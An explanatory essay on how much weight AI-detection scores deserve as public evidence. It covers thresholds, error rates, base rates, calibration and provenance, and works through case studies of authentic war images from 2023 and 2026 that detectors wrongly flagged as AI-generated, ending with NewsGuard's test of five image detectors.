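# How much weight AI-detection scores should carry as public evidence

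## What a detection score says and what it leaves out

AI detection means examining a photograph, video, recording or text to find out whether artificial intelligence made or altered it. Most people encounter it through commercial software that gives an uploaded file a score, often a percentage beside a label such as "likely AI-generated". Journalists cite these scores when they call a war photograph fake. Platforms use them to label content, and teachers, publishers and judges receive them as evidence about what a person did. A public verdict is a published or official finding, with consequences for someone, that something is or is not AI-made. How much a score can contribute to a public verdict depends on how often the software errs and on what else people know about the file, neither of which the software displays.

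### How a detector produces a score

A detector, also called a classifier, is a program that learns from examples rather than following rules written by its developers. The developers collect many authentic and synthetic files and label each one. During training, the program computes a score for a file, compares it with the label, and adjusts its internal settings slightly so that similar files will score closer to the right answer next time. After many rounds, it responds to statistical regularities that separate the two groups, such as fine texture in images or the predictability of the next word in prose.

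Hive's *Image and Video Detection*, the technical documentation for one commercial detector, describes a model trained on millions of AI-made and human-made images, the latter including photographs, artworks and memes from across the web. For each new image, the model returns two scores between 0 and 1, "ai_generated" and "not_ai_generated", which always add up to 1. It also returns scores estimating which generator made the image. Hive runs a separate model for deepfakes, which it defines as images where AI has mapped one person's face onto another's. That model scores every face in the image and returns the highest result.

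The division into two models matters because a detector recognises only the kinds of material it was trained on. In February 2024, shirin anlen and Raquel Vázquez Llorente of the human rights organisation WITNESS tested a sample of publicly available tools. They reported in GIJN's *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year* that a detector of AI-generated images rated a screenshot from a face-swapped video of Vladimir Putin as likely real, because it had not been trained on face swaps. Those tools have since changed, but other detectors can make the same kind of error on material outside their training. The two researchers also found that most online detectors gave users too little information about their training data and last update to interpret the result. A detector is opaque when outsiders cannot inspect details such as its training data, version, threshold or error rates.

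### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which the software labels a file AI-generated. Hive recommends 0.9 for images and 0.9 on any single frame for AI-generated video, and it advises customers to adjust these starting values to their own use. At the 0.9 threshold, the software would label an image that scores 0.91 as AI-generated but not one that scores 0.89, although the scores are nearly the same. Turnitin, which sells software for checking student work, uses a less visible threshold. Its *Why is the AI Writing Detection report score showing as \*%?* explains that the company replaces any result from 1 to 19 per cent with an asterisk to avoid possible false positives.

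Two rates describe what a threshold does. The false-positive rate is the share of authentic files that the detector wrongly labels AI-generated. The detection rate is the share of AI-generated files that it labels correctly. Raising the threshold lowers both, so a developer who wants fewer false alarms must accept more misses.

Developers can choose a false-positive rate first and then set the threshold to match it. *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) chose 5 per cent. It scored 5,000 authentic images and set the threshold at the 4,751st lowest score, which left 249 images above it. The 5 per cent rate carries over to new images only if they resemble those 5,000. *IdeaLens* (2026), a detector of AI-originated ideas in long texts, used 80,000 human documents to set a threshold for a 1 per cent false-positive rate. It then measured the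 rate again in every later evaluation, because a threshold fitted to one kind of writing may not hold for another. A false-positive rate therefore depends on the detector, the threshold and the kind of files tested, and a company that advertises a rate without describing the files has left out information needed to interpret it.

No choice of threshold removes both errors so long as some files could have come from either source. The mathematical scientist Santiago Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, sets out the standard result for texts. If human and AI texts are equally common, the lowest average error that any detector can reach is

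½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (the two sources produce every text with the same probability) to 1 (no text could come from both). With a distance of 0.9, even a perfect algorithm errs 5 per cent of the time. Better software brings a detector closer to this floor. Lowering the floor itself takes more evidence, or evidence of another kind.

### Watermarks and provenance records

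People often call watermarks and provenance records "AI detection" too, but they supply a different kind of evidence. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) separates the usual question about a file, whether it looks fake, from the question of where it came from. Classifiers address the first question, while watermarks and provenance records address the second.

A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator adds to its output so that a matching detector can find it later. A positive result points to one company's system, but a negative result is much weaker evidence because the file may come from another company's generator or one that adds no watermark, or later processing may have damaged the signal. As a result, a fact-checker has to upload a picture to each AI provider's system in turn, according to IPTC (2026), the news media's technical standards body.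 Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on marking AI content commit to having a remedy for this in place by 2 February 2027.

A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, describing how the file was made and edited. The best-known format is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The digital signature reveals later tampering with the record but, as Schnell points out, does not establish that the record was true or complete to begin with. Hive's detector returns any C2PA data separately from the classifier's scores, and Hive warns customers that such data can be stripped or falsified. Because records can be removed, the absence of one is poor evidence of whether AI made the file.

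Both technologies are likely to become more common in Europe. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain the duties that have applied under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. Providers must mark synthetic output in a machine-readable form and give people a way to detect the mark. If a generator's maker ignores these rules, a classifier may be the only technical check available for the generator's files.

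### What a flag is worth

Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2 per cent. If it flags a picture, how likely is the picture to be synthetic?

The two rates alone are not enough to determine how likely a flagged file is to be synthetic. They describe how the detector behaves when a file's origin is already known, while a person looking at a flag has to infer the origin from the result. The rates do give the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is if the file is synthetic than if it is authentic. For a flag from this detector, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.02, or 47.5.

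The missing ingredient is the base rate, the share of AI-generated files among those under test, before anyone sees a score. Bayes' rule combines the two. It takes its simplest form in odds, which compare the chance that something is so with the chance that it is not:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds that a file is synthetic are called prior odds before the detection result and posterior odds after it. If 1 per cent of files are synthetic, the prior odds are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies these by 47.5, so the posterior odds are 47.5 to 99, a probability of 32 per cent.

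Counting files gives the same result. Among 10,000 files at that base rate, 100 are synthetic, and the detector catches 95 of them. The other 9,900 are authentic, and it wrongly flags 2 per cent of those, or 198. So 95 of the 293 flags are correct. The table shows the same count for other base rates.

| Synthetic files among 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
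| 10 (0.1 per cent) | about 10 | about 200 | 5 per cent |
| 100 (1 per cent) | 95 | 198 | 32 per cent |
| 1,000 (10 per cent) | 950 | 180 | 84 per cent |
| 5,000 (50 per cent) | 4,750 | 100 | 98 per cent |

The detector is the same in every row.

For anyone weighing an accusation, the false-positive rate deserves more attention than the detection rate. In a similar example from Schnell, the false-positive rate is 5 per cent instead of 2, and only 16 per cent of flags are right at a base rate of 1 per cent. Increasing the invented detector's detection rate from 95 to 100 per cent would raise its likelihood ratio only from 47.5 to 50. Halving its false-positive rate from 2 to 1 per cent would double the ratio to 95, but even then slightly fewer than half of its flags would be right at the same base rate.

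A pass is also evidence. The likelihood ratio here is 0.05 ÷ 0.98, or about one twentieth, so a pass cuts the odds that a file is fake by a factor of nearly twenty. If half of all files are fake, about 5 per cent of those that pass are fake.

An editor can usually only estimate the base rate, which differs between a random sample of a news agency's archive and a folder of pictures that readers have sent in because something looked odd. For a single file, the prior odds should also reflect details particular to it, such as who published it first. Corroboration, meaning support from evidence that does not depend on the detector, changes the odds through the same multiplication. Suppose the flagged picture from the 1 per cent population matches a second camera angle, and such a match is ten times as probable for an authentic picture as for a synthetic one. The probability that the picture is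 fake then falls from 32 per cent to less than 5 per cent.

A second detector adds less evidence than it seems to. Multiplying the two detectors' likelihood ratios is correct only if their errors are independent, and detectors trained on similar files may well misclassify the same photograph.

### Reading "97 per cent"

Most commercial tools display a percentage. For some text detectors it measures an amount of text, although a reader would naturally take "97 per cent AI-generated" to mean a 97 per cent chance that the file is fake. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) describes its percentage as the share of the document that contains AI-generated or AI-assisted writing, so 30 per cent of a ten-page paper is roughly three pages. Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* also defines its figure as an amount of text. GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI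 Scan Results* says its percentage is the model's probability and should not be read as a share of the text.

Originality.ai, another seller of text detection, has changed its definition of the score. An earlier version of *Is That Text AI or Not*, by the company's founder Jonathan Gillham, defined the score as the model's confidence and warned in capitals that it did not mean a share of the text. Under that definition, a result of 60 per cent original and 40 per cent AI was correct for a writer who had worked unaided. The current version, written for release 5.0 of the software, defines the score as the percentage of AI involvement, though a comparison table further down still calls it confidence. Anyone who quotes an Originality.ai score as evidence needs to say which version of the software produced it.

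Even when the number stands for a probability, it has to be calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the files that score 90 per cent should be synthetic. Training does not guarantee this, and neither does the fact that Hive's two numbers add up to 1, since the software scales them to do so. A detector can rank files well while its percentages are far too high. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, found this overconfidence in three deepfake detectors, and it was worst on the generators they detected least well.

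In principle, a developer can calibrate a detector simply by collecting files of known origin, recording how often the files at each score were synthetic, and converting scores into those frequencies. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) applied a calibration step to nine existing image detectors. In Biswas's tests, about 100 labelled video frames were enough, provided they came from the generator in question, but an editor with an anonymous picture has no such frames.

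The weight a score deserves also depends on the condition of the file. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) found that the average and spread of raw scores shift with image quality, for both real and fake images. Its method therefore compares an image's score with the scores typical of real and fake images of the same quality. This amounts to calculating a likelihood ratio for the individual score, which is more precise than applying the single ratio of 47.5 used above to every flag. That figure is an average over all files past the threshold, and a file that barely passes it will usually warrant a lower one.

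Even a perfectly calibrated score depends on the base rate in the collection used to calibrate it. Suppose a developer calibrates a detector on a collection in which half the files are synthetic. A score of 97 per cent then means odds of 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1, and since the prior odds in that collection were even, the likelihood ratio is also about 32. If a fact-checker uses the tool on a stream of pictures of which 1 per cent are synthetic, the odds become 32 to 99, and a picture that scores 97 per cent has only about a 25 per cent chance of being synthetic. Had the developer calibrated on a collection with only 1 per cent synthetic files, the same score would imply a likelihood ratio of about 3,200, which is evidence about a hundred times as strong.

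Some sellers of AI detectors advise restraint in using the scores. GPTZero recommends against using a result as the only proof in a disciplinary case, and Turnitin describes its score as one data point for a teacher to weigh with others.

### What counts as "AI-generated"

These rates all assume that each file is either AI-generated or not, but many files don't fit clearly into either category. Gazis and colleagues describe a range from everyday edits such as cropping and sharpening, through removing an object or retouching a face, to wholly invented scenes and speech. The distinction is unclear even for ordinary photos because, as anlen and Vázquez Llorente note, iPhone functions such as Night mode and Portrait mode already use AI on pictures of real events.

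European law now draws a line across this range, but to decide what providers must mark, not what detectors should look for. The European Commission exempts standard editing, such as noise reduction, minor colour correction and colouring black-and-white pictures. The exemption does not cover edits that affect the meaning, style or intent of the content, such as inserting a person into a photograph or replacing a face. Content that mixes human and AI material can still count as synthetic.

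Detectors use their own definitions of AI-generated media. Hive says its main image model targets media that is "entirely AI-generated", which excludes a real photograph with one false detail. In their 2024 tests, the WITNESS researchers used an image generator to replace a car with a tank in a photograph of Ukrainian refugees. The tool they tried rated the result as unlikely to be AI-generated. That might be the right answer for a detector of wholly generated images, but the picture would still have deceived a newspaper reader.

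Definitions of what counts as AI-generated text conflict. The European Commission lists AI translation as an exempt form of editing, while Pangram names AI translation into English as an ordinary cause of an "AI-assisted" score. The older scheme in Gillham's *Is That Text AI or Not* counted a human text as human after light AI editing (a change of about 5 per cent) but as AI-generated after heavy AI editing. If an author drafts a chapter alone and has a chatbot rework the sentences, flagging the chapter as AI may therefore be a false positive under one definition and a correct detection under another. The false-positive rate for such work is undefined until someone chooses a definition.

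Even a correct label may not settle the decision. Schnell divides an accusation against a student into steps: the text resembles machine output, so a machine produced it, so this student used AI, so this student broke the rules. Each step needs its own evidence, and a detector provides evidence for the first two at most. A photograph correctly labeled as authentic can still mislead people if it is presented with a false date or place. Editors, platforms, publishers and judges also start from different prior odds, and their mistakes cause different harms to themselves and to the people they judge.

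## Authentic war images that detectors called fake, 2023 and 2026

In October 2023 and March 2026, social media users cited AI detectors as proof that authentic images from wars in the Middle East were fake. Journalists and forensic specialists then gathered other evidence about the same images, which can be used to estimate how much weight the detector results deserved.

### A photograph from October 2023

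A few days after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli government accounts on X posted a photograph of a charred body, which they described as a murdered baby. 404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors* (2023) reports that the American commentator Ben Shapiro shared the picture on 12 October. That afternoon Jackson Hinkle, who had more than half a million followers, posted a screenshot from AI or Not, a free image detector that had labelled the picture AI-generated. 404 Media's reporter uploaded the photograph and got the same label. One post that presented such a screenshot as proof drew more than 21 million views before it was removed, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (2023).

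A Community Note, a correction that X's users write and rate, also called the photograph AI-generated. Poynter (2023) reported that the note later disappeared. Another user had pointed out in a competing note that detectors often return different results for the same image (Birdwatch Archive, *Birdwatch Note*, 2023).

Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that the photograph showed no sign of AI. A table leg and a screw had straight, regular edges, which image generators of the time usually distorted. The shadows of a man's fingers, a white sheet and what looked like a gurney were consistent with a light from above. Farid's own classifiers rated the picture real, and so did four other tools that the reporter tried. AI or Not also rated the two other photographs in the same Israeli post as real, and one of them showed the same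 body from another angle. Those ratings deserve no more trust than the tool's flag on the first photograph. The second angle is still useful evidence, because a forger would have had to keep two views of the scene consistent.

AI or Not later changed its result to "inconclusive". The company told X users that someone had compressed the image and altered it to obscure identifying details, and said it had refined the detector. It did not declare the photograph authentic, but it no longer supported the result shown in the screenshots.

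Farid's analysis addressed only whether AI had made the photograph. He could not say what the photograph showed or when it was taken, and he thought a coroner would have to identify the remains. His finding therefore neither confirmed nor refuted Israel's description of the body.

### The café video of March 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and by the second week of the war a rumour that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died was spreading on every large platform. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026), a timeline for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, cites a count of 218,580 appearances of the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" between 9 and 17 March. When Netanyahu gave a televised briefing on 12 March, users circulated a freeze-frame in which part of his palm looked like a sixth finger, and concluded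 that AI had made the footage.

On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from the Sataf café on the outskirts of Jerusalem, joking about the rumour and holding up both hands. Users ran the clip through Hive's detector, which scored it 96.9 per cent and rated it "likely to be AI-Generated". *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), written for the ratings company NewsGuard, describes how anti-Israel and pro-Iran accounts then presented the result as proof that Netanyahu had been killed. Even a correct flag could not have proved his death, because a living politician's staff can also publish a synthetic video, for instance to conceal an injury.

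GetReal Security, a detection company that Farid co-founded, analysed the clip's sound and picture and found no sign that AI had generated or manipulated either. At Northwestern University, V.S. Subrahmanian and Marco Postiglione analysed the café clip and a second video that Netanyahu posted the next day. Tuquero calls their results mixed but gives no breakdown, and mixed results are weak evidence either way. Sceptics had also read the date on the café's till as 2024, but the Northwestern researchers found that it was in 2026.

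The Indian fact-checking site BOOM sent the video to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a service run by the human rights organisation WITNESS that passes suspect files to outside forensic specialists. Chowdhury (2026) reports in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* that three independent teams examined it. They used programs that check lip movements, look for swapped faces and inconsistent pixels, and compare a person's motion with natural behaviour. Some flagged anomalies, such as irregular pixels around the coffee cup, which the specialists attributed to the sharp contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. None of the three teams found significant evidence of AI manipulation, and the overall verdict was "very likely authentic".

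A verdict of "authentic" is useful evidence only if the same specialists can also recognize fakes. The force's record suggests that they can. In June 2025 Israel's foreign minister posted a clip of an apparent precision strike on the gates of Evin prison in Tehran. Forensic analysis indicated that AI had probably made it, and the force's specialists agreed, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Full Fact's *Is a viral clip of JFK disagreeing with Israeli policy real* reports that three of the force's teams all judged a clip of President Kennedy "likely manipulated". The teams rely partly on classifiers, so their errors may overlap with those of commercial detectors. Their advantage is that a person examines each anomaly and considers what else could have caused it.

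The strongest evidence came from the café. Reuters (2026) matched the interior to file images and confirmed the date from several photos and videos of the visit that the café had posted that Sunday. Tuquero also compared the interior with a September 2025 video of the café and found the same beams and pair of shelves.

### Possible causes of the false result

Nobody outside Hive can say for certain why its detector scored the clip so high, and the company did not answer two emails from NewsGuard. Blachez and colleagues suggest that someone applied a filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background. WITNESS's specialists thought the blurred background and smooth skin probably came from portrait mode, a phone setting that keeps the subject sharp and softens the rest. Compression may also explain the score, since it removes fine texture. Chowdhury blames heavy compression for many of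 the oddities that viewers took for signs of AI, and AI or Not gave compression as one reason for its withdrawn result in 2023.

These explanations are all guesses, and they could all be true. Someone could test the portrait-mode explanation by filming at the same table with portrait mode on and off and uploading both clips to Hive, but no published account describes such a test. Hive's recommended threshold for video may also have contributed. A single frame that reaches 0.9 is enough to flag a video, so a few badly blurred frames can flag an otherwise unremarkable clip.

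The flag was an error by Hive's own definition, which covers only entirely AI-generated media. Portrait mode and some filters use AI, so a detector built to find any trace of AI processing might have been right to flag the same clip. But that result would have had no bearing on whether Netanyahu had sat in the café.

AFP (2026) describes authentic war photographs that people had "enhanced" with AI, which changed details in pictures of real events. In one widely shared image of an American pilot who had parachuted into Kuwait, the pilot appears to have four fingers on each hand. Fact-checkers who detect AI in such a picture still have to check separately whether the event took place.

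### What the score was worth

If we generously assume that Hive calibrated its score on an even mix of authentic and synthetic videos, the likelihood ratio is 96.9 to 3.1, or about 31. This is the same calculation used earlier for the 97 per cent score.

The prior probability that this video was fake was much lower than one half. A fake would have required Netanyahu to be dead or unable to appear, his government to hide this in the middle of a war, and the café to help. Tal Hagin, an analyst of wartime misinformation, told BOOM that proving a video from an official government account is AI-generated takes far more evidence than proving the same of a random TikTok clip. But official accounts do post synthetic material. Examples include the Evin clip and a picture of a child's bloodied backpack that an official Iranian account posted after a strike hit a school in the city of Minab. AFP found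 that the picture was very likely AI-generated.

General figures on AI fakes are only a rough guide to whether a particular image is fake. As of October 2023, researchers had found few AI fakes of the war in Gaza, and most misleading images were real footage from other places or earlier conflicts. By April 2026, AFP had published more than 500 debunks of false information about the Iran war, and between a fifth and a quarter of them involved AI, according to Chopra (2026) in *What's real anymore?*. These figures justify more suspicion of disputed images than in 2023. But AFP's figures cover only claims that fact-checkers had already found to be false, so the share involving AI is far too high to use as the prior probability that a video from a prime minister's own account is AI-generated.

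If the prior probability that the video is fake is 1 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 31 raises it to only about 24 per cent. Even a reader who accepted every assumption in Hive's favour should have thought the video about three times as likely to be authentic as fake.

The café evidence then shifts the odds back toward the video being authentic. The matching interior is the weaker part of this evidence, because a forger can copy a room from old pictures. The fake Evin clip, for example, contained still images of the gates from a 2021 article. The café's own photos and videos of the visit are stronger evidence, because a forger would have needed the owners' cooperation or a second set of fakes that agreed with the first. Suppose the two together are 100 times as probable if the video is authentic as if it is fake. This figure is an assumption, but a ratio of only 31 would be enough to cancel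 the Hive score.

| Prior probability that the video is fake | After the Hive score | After the score and the café evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 3 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 24 per cent | 0.3 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 78 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 97 per cent | 24 per cent |

The last row is for a reader who began with no opinion on whether the video was authentic. Only this reader can take the score at face value, and even then the café evidence makes the video more likely authentic than fake.

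A sceptic can reject the calculation by supposing that the café took part in the deception, which would make its photos nearly as probable if the rumour were true as if it were false. The sceptic would then have to suppose the same of each new witness, including the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, who appeared with Netanyahu in another video on 17 March, and the prior probability of a conspiracy falls as the number of participants grows.

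These figures also depend on Hive's score being well calibrated on wartime phone video, which no published evidence establishes. If blurred backgrounds commonly produce high scores on authentic clips, the true likelihood ratio for this clip was well below 31. One failure is weak evidence of how often this happens. Hive correctly classified all 15 authentic war photographs in a test that NewsGuard ran a few weeks later.

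### Choosing which score to share

Hive's result was one of several that people could have posted. Chopra notes that other tools gave the opposite result for the café video. An X post of 15 March, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Where Is Netanyahu?* (2026), gave Netanyahu's "new video" a 78.9 per cent likelihood of being AI-generated. On the same generous assumption about calibration, that score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of less than 4, about an eighth of the weight of 96.9 per cent, so users who wanted proof of a death had good reason to prefer the higher score.

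This preference changes what a screenshot is worth. The detector imagined earlier, with its false-positive rate of 2 per cent, gives a flag a likelihood ratio of 47.5 only if someone picks one detector in advance and reports whatever it returns. Now suppose that someone tries ten such detectors, whose errors are independent, and posts a flag if any of them produces one. With a synthetic file, at least one flag is practically certain. With an authentic file, the chance of at least one is

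1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

so the likelihood ratio falls to 1 ÷ 0.18, or about 5.5. With a prior of 1 per cent, the chance that the file is fake is then about 5 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the honest single test. The screenshot looks identical in both cases.

Real detectors make some of the same errors, so the chance that at least one of ten wrongly flags an authentic image is lower than this calculation implies. But users can also test different versions of the file, which adds chances for a false flag because a cropped copy, a screenshot and a recompressed download may all score differently on the same detector.

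Test results can be reported selectively without anyone being dishonest. If many people each run one test, those who get a flag have something exciting to post, while most who get a pass post nothing. Readers then see a series of flags and few, if any, of the passes.

A flag is much weaker evidence once passes are reported too. With the same invented detector, one flag and one independent pass give a combined likelihood ratio of about 2.4, which is almost no evidence. In the 2023 case, the screenshot from AI or Not circulated without the four passes that 404 Media obtained from other tools. Farid said at the time that the dozens of available tools split about evenly between real and fake, which left "not a lot of signal".

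Some individual scores carry almost no information, even when nobody has cherry-picked them. 404 Media's reporter ran an authentic New York Times photograph of a Palestinian journalist killed in Gaza through another free detector, which scored it 52 per cent likely to be artificial. If that score was calibrated on an even mix of real and AI-generated images, its likelihood ratio is 1.08. Someone who wanted to discredit the photograph could still have posted the result as "more likely AI than not".

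### Answers from chatbots

Many of the verdicts in the Netanyahu affair came from Grok, the chatbot built into X, and should be considered separately from detector scores. A detector has a threshold, and testers can measure its error rates on files of known origin. A chatbot answers in prose that may change with the question and can sound more certain than a score, but it gives the reader no number to calibrate.

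On 13 March, Grok told users that Netanyahu's hand "clearly shows six fingers" and called this a classic sign of AI. Human users had already made the same mistake, as Chowdhury points out, and Grok's reply made it look independently checked. Extra fingers had also become weak evidence, because newer generators had largely stopped producing them. Grok later called the café video a deepfake too. When Netanyahu posted footage of himself talking to people outdoors, a Community Note labelled it fake because a ring seemed to vanish from his finger, which Chowdhury attributes to compression or dropped frames.

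Chatbots also mistake fake images for real ones. When Full Fact tested them, Grok and one of Google's Gemini models said a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral was a real photograph. Chatbots also misjudged a photograph of a graveyard in Minab. Because no detector produced these answers, they don't belong in an estimate of any detector's false-positive rate, though commentators sometimes list such cases as failures of AI detection.

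### Heatmaps and error-level analysis

Other users posted images that resembled the output of forensic software. On 1 March 2026 a strike hit Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran, and the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed the aftermath for a state-affiliated Iranian outlet. The Guardian and The Telegraph published his photographs. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist then posted coloured "heatmap overlays" of them, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and called the photographs "very likely all AI-generated images".

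A forensic heatmap uses colour to show where a program has found irregularities in an image. For *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, anlen and Alimardani (2026) asked specialists to examine the heatmaps from X. Nikos Sarris, a researcher in media verification, said the heatmaps did not pick out any meaningful feature of the scene. He added that detectors of AI-generated images typically assess a picture as a whole, while maps of suspicious patches are more common in tools for finding older kinds of editing. İlke Demir, who runs a company that works on the origins of media, thought the heatmaps were themselves AI-generated. Their colour legend read "Low / High / Map", which makes no sense as a scale.

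Kouchari responded by posting the original and edited versions side by side. The people were in identical positions in both, but the edited versions had been heavily processed. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had photographed the same scene seconds later from another position. Both men worked for the same wire service, so their pictures are less independent than pictures from rival agencies would be. Buyers of agency pictures also had reason to be careful that month. Baig and Kietzmann (2026) report in *Fact check* that AI-generated images supplied by another agency, SalamPix, had fooled international outlets, including their own, Deutsche Welle. Even so, Vakili's picture is strong evidence, because a forger would have to reproduce the same place consistently from both positions.

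The invented heatmaps had no evidential weight. Anyone can make one as easily for an authentic photograph as for a synthetic one, so a heatmap's likelihood ratio is 1.

The second Tehran case involved a real technique, error-level analysis. On 9 March The New York Times published Arash Khamooshi's photograph of a crowd in Enghelab Square after Mojtaba Khamenei was announced as supreme leader. An X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute claimed the picture was fabricated and posted an error-level analysis as evidence. The thread drew more than 600,000 views.

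Error-level analysis relies on JPEG files losing detail each time they are saved. The analyst saves the picture again at a known quality and maps how much each area changes. A patch pasted in from another file may have been saved a different number of times, so it may change by a different amount and stand out on the map. The method works best on a file close to the original, and sharp edges and fine texture can stand out even in an unedited picture. Because it looks for differences between parts of a picture, it was never a test for wholly generated images.

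The journalist Craig Silverman found that the institute had applied the method to a screenshot of an Instagram post, with the app's buttons and text still in the frame. Taking a screenshot re-saves the image, which overwrites much of the compression history that the method needs. TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation* reports that the newspaper made the same objection, saying the analysis used a re-posted copy and misread ordinary compression.

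The account also published a "normal map" of the screenshot. Computer graphics designers use normal maps to make flat surfaces look three-dimensional under light. A normal map of a photograph turns changes in brightness into coloured patterns, which contain no information about where the picture came from. Silverman calls such displays "forensic cosplay". Few readers can tell them from competent analysis, and the Times's correction reached far fewer people than the accusation, according to anlen and Alimardani.

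### The liar's dividend

In *Deep Fakes*, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) predicted that convincing fakes would also help people caught doing something real, an effect they named the "liar's dividend." Someone shown in a damaging recording can more easily escape blame by calling it synthetic, because the public knows that recordings can be faked.

Journalists now use the term more broadly, for any dismissal of genuine evidence as AI. The café video fits only this broad sense, because the people who rejected it were attacking Netanyahu and had nothing of their own to deny. The Niloofar Square photographs are closer to the original meaning because they document harm for which someone might have to answer. President Trump made a sweeping denial when he wrote that buildings and ships "shown to be on fire are not" and that AI had generated the images. Some pictures of the war did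 show fires that never happened, but his statement was general enough to dismiss the authentic ones too.

A false positive makes it more persuasive to deny that an authentic image is real. Sam Gregory, the executive director of WITNESS, told BOOM that the realism of AI already provides an "instant alibi" that needs no supporting evidence. A detector's score adds what looks like evidence, from a source with no apparent stake in the war. Gregory said human rights groups now have conflict footage checked in advance through the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force because they expect someone to call any damaging recording AI-generated.

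## NewsGuard's 2026 test of five image detectors

Hive's error on the café video does not show how often detectors wrongly flag authentic images. Blachez and colleagues tested five detectors in late April and early May 2026 for NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings of news sources. They chose 15 authentic images related to the Iran war from sources including Reuters, the Associated Press, The New York Times, The Guardian and Google Earth.

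The team made two AI-altered copies of each image, using ChatGPT for five images, Gemini for five and Grok for five. For the lightly enhanced copy, the team asked for better lighting and a blurred background. For the heavily altered copy, it asked for a change in what the image appeared to document, such as a missile hitting a ship or smoke rising from a nuclear facility. Every scene appears in all three versions, so differences in results between versions come from the editing, not the subject.

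The team ran all 45 images through Hive, AI or Not, ZeroGPT, Sightengine and ScamAI, using the free or cheapest version of each. They counted any score of 50 per cent or more as a flag. At the 90 per cent threshold Hive recommends, Hive would have flagged the same number of images or fewer.

| Detector | Authentic images flagged (of 15) | Lightly enhanced images flagged (of 15) | Heavily altered images flagged (of 15) |
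|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |

NewsGuard published the results for lightly enhanced images as percentages from 27 to 93, which are converted to counts in the table. It reported Hive's result on the heavily altered images as both nine images and 73.33 per cent, but nine of 15 is 60 per cent and 73.33 per cent is 11 images. Either figure fits NewsGuard's statement that Hive and Sightengine did worst on these images, so the calculations below use both.

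Overall, the detectors wrongly flagged authentic images in 10 of 75 tests, or 13 per cent. That rate depends heavily on which tools the team picked. Without ScamAI, it would have been 4 of 60, or 7 per cent.

### From counts to likelihood ratios

ScamAI flagged 80 per cent of the heavily altered images and 40 per cent of the authentic ones, so it was twice as likely to flag a heavily altered image as an authentic one (a likelihood ratio of 2). The ratio was about 4.7 for ZeroGPT and 15 for AI or Not.

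Suppose an editor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has used AI to change what a picture shows. A flag from ScamAI raises this to 18 per cent, one from ZeroGPT to 34 per cent, and one from AI or Not to 63 per cent. AI or Not's figure is based on a single false positive, and a second would have halved its likelihood ratio to 7.5.

For Hive and Sightengine, which flagged no authentic images, the calculation would divide by zero and give an infinite ratio. That would make a flag conclusive whatever else the editor knew about the picture, and 15 images cannot justify such a conclusion. If a detector's true false-positive rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes 15 authentic images in a row is

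(1 − p)¹⁵

A detector that wrongly flags one authentic image in 20 would still pass all 15 about 46 per cent of the time. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to set limits on an error rate, finds the rate at which a result with no errors would have only a 2.5 per cent chance:

1 − 0.025^(1/15) ≈ 0.22

The results for both tools are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with an actual false-positive rate of up to about 22 per cent. Sightengine detected a third of the heavily altered images, so if its false-positive rate were that high, its flag would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

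Testing more images quickly narrows the range of plausible false-positive rates. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, ran 200 authentic photographs through Hive without a false positive, which puts the upper limit on the rate at 1.8 per cent for photographs of that kind.

Statisticians often handle a zero by adding a half to the counts of flagged and unflagged images in both groups. Sightengine's 5 flags on altered images become 5.5 of 16, and its 0 flags on authentic images become 0.5 of 16. The likelihood ratio is then 5.5 ÷ 0.5, or 11. Hive's is 19 or 23, depending on which of NewsGuard's figures is right, and AI or Not's falls from 15 to about 10. These are rough estimates, and they depend heavily on the choice of correction when a count is zero. Adding one instead of a half would give Sightengine a ratio of 6.

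### Fewer false alarms, more misses

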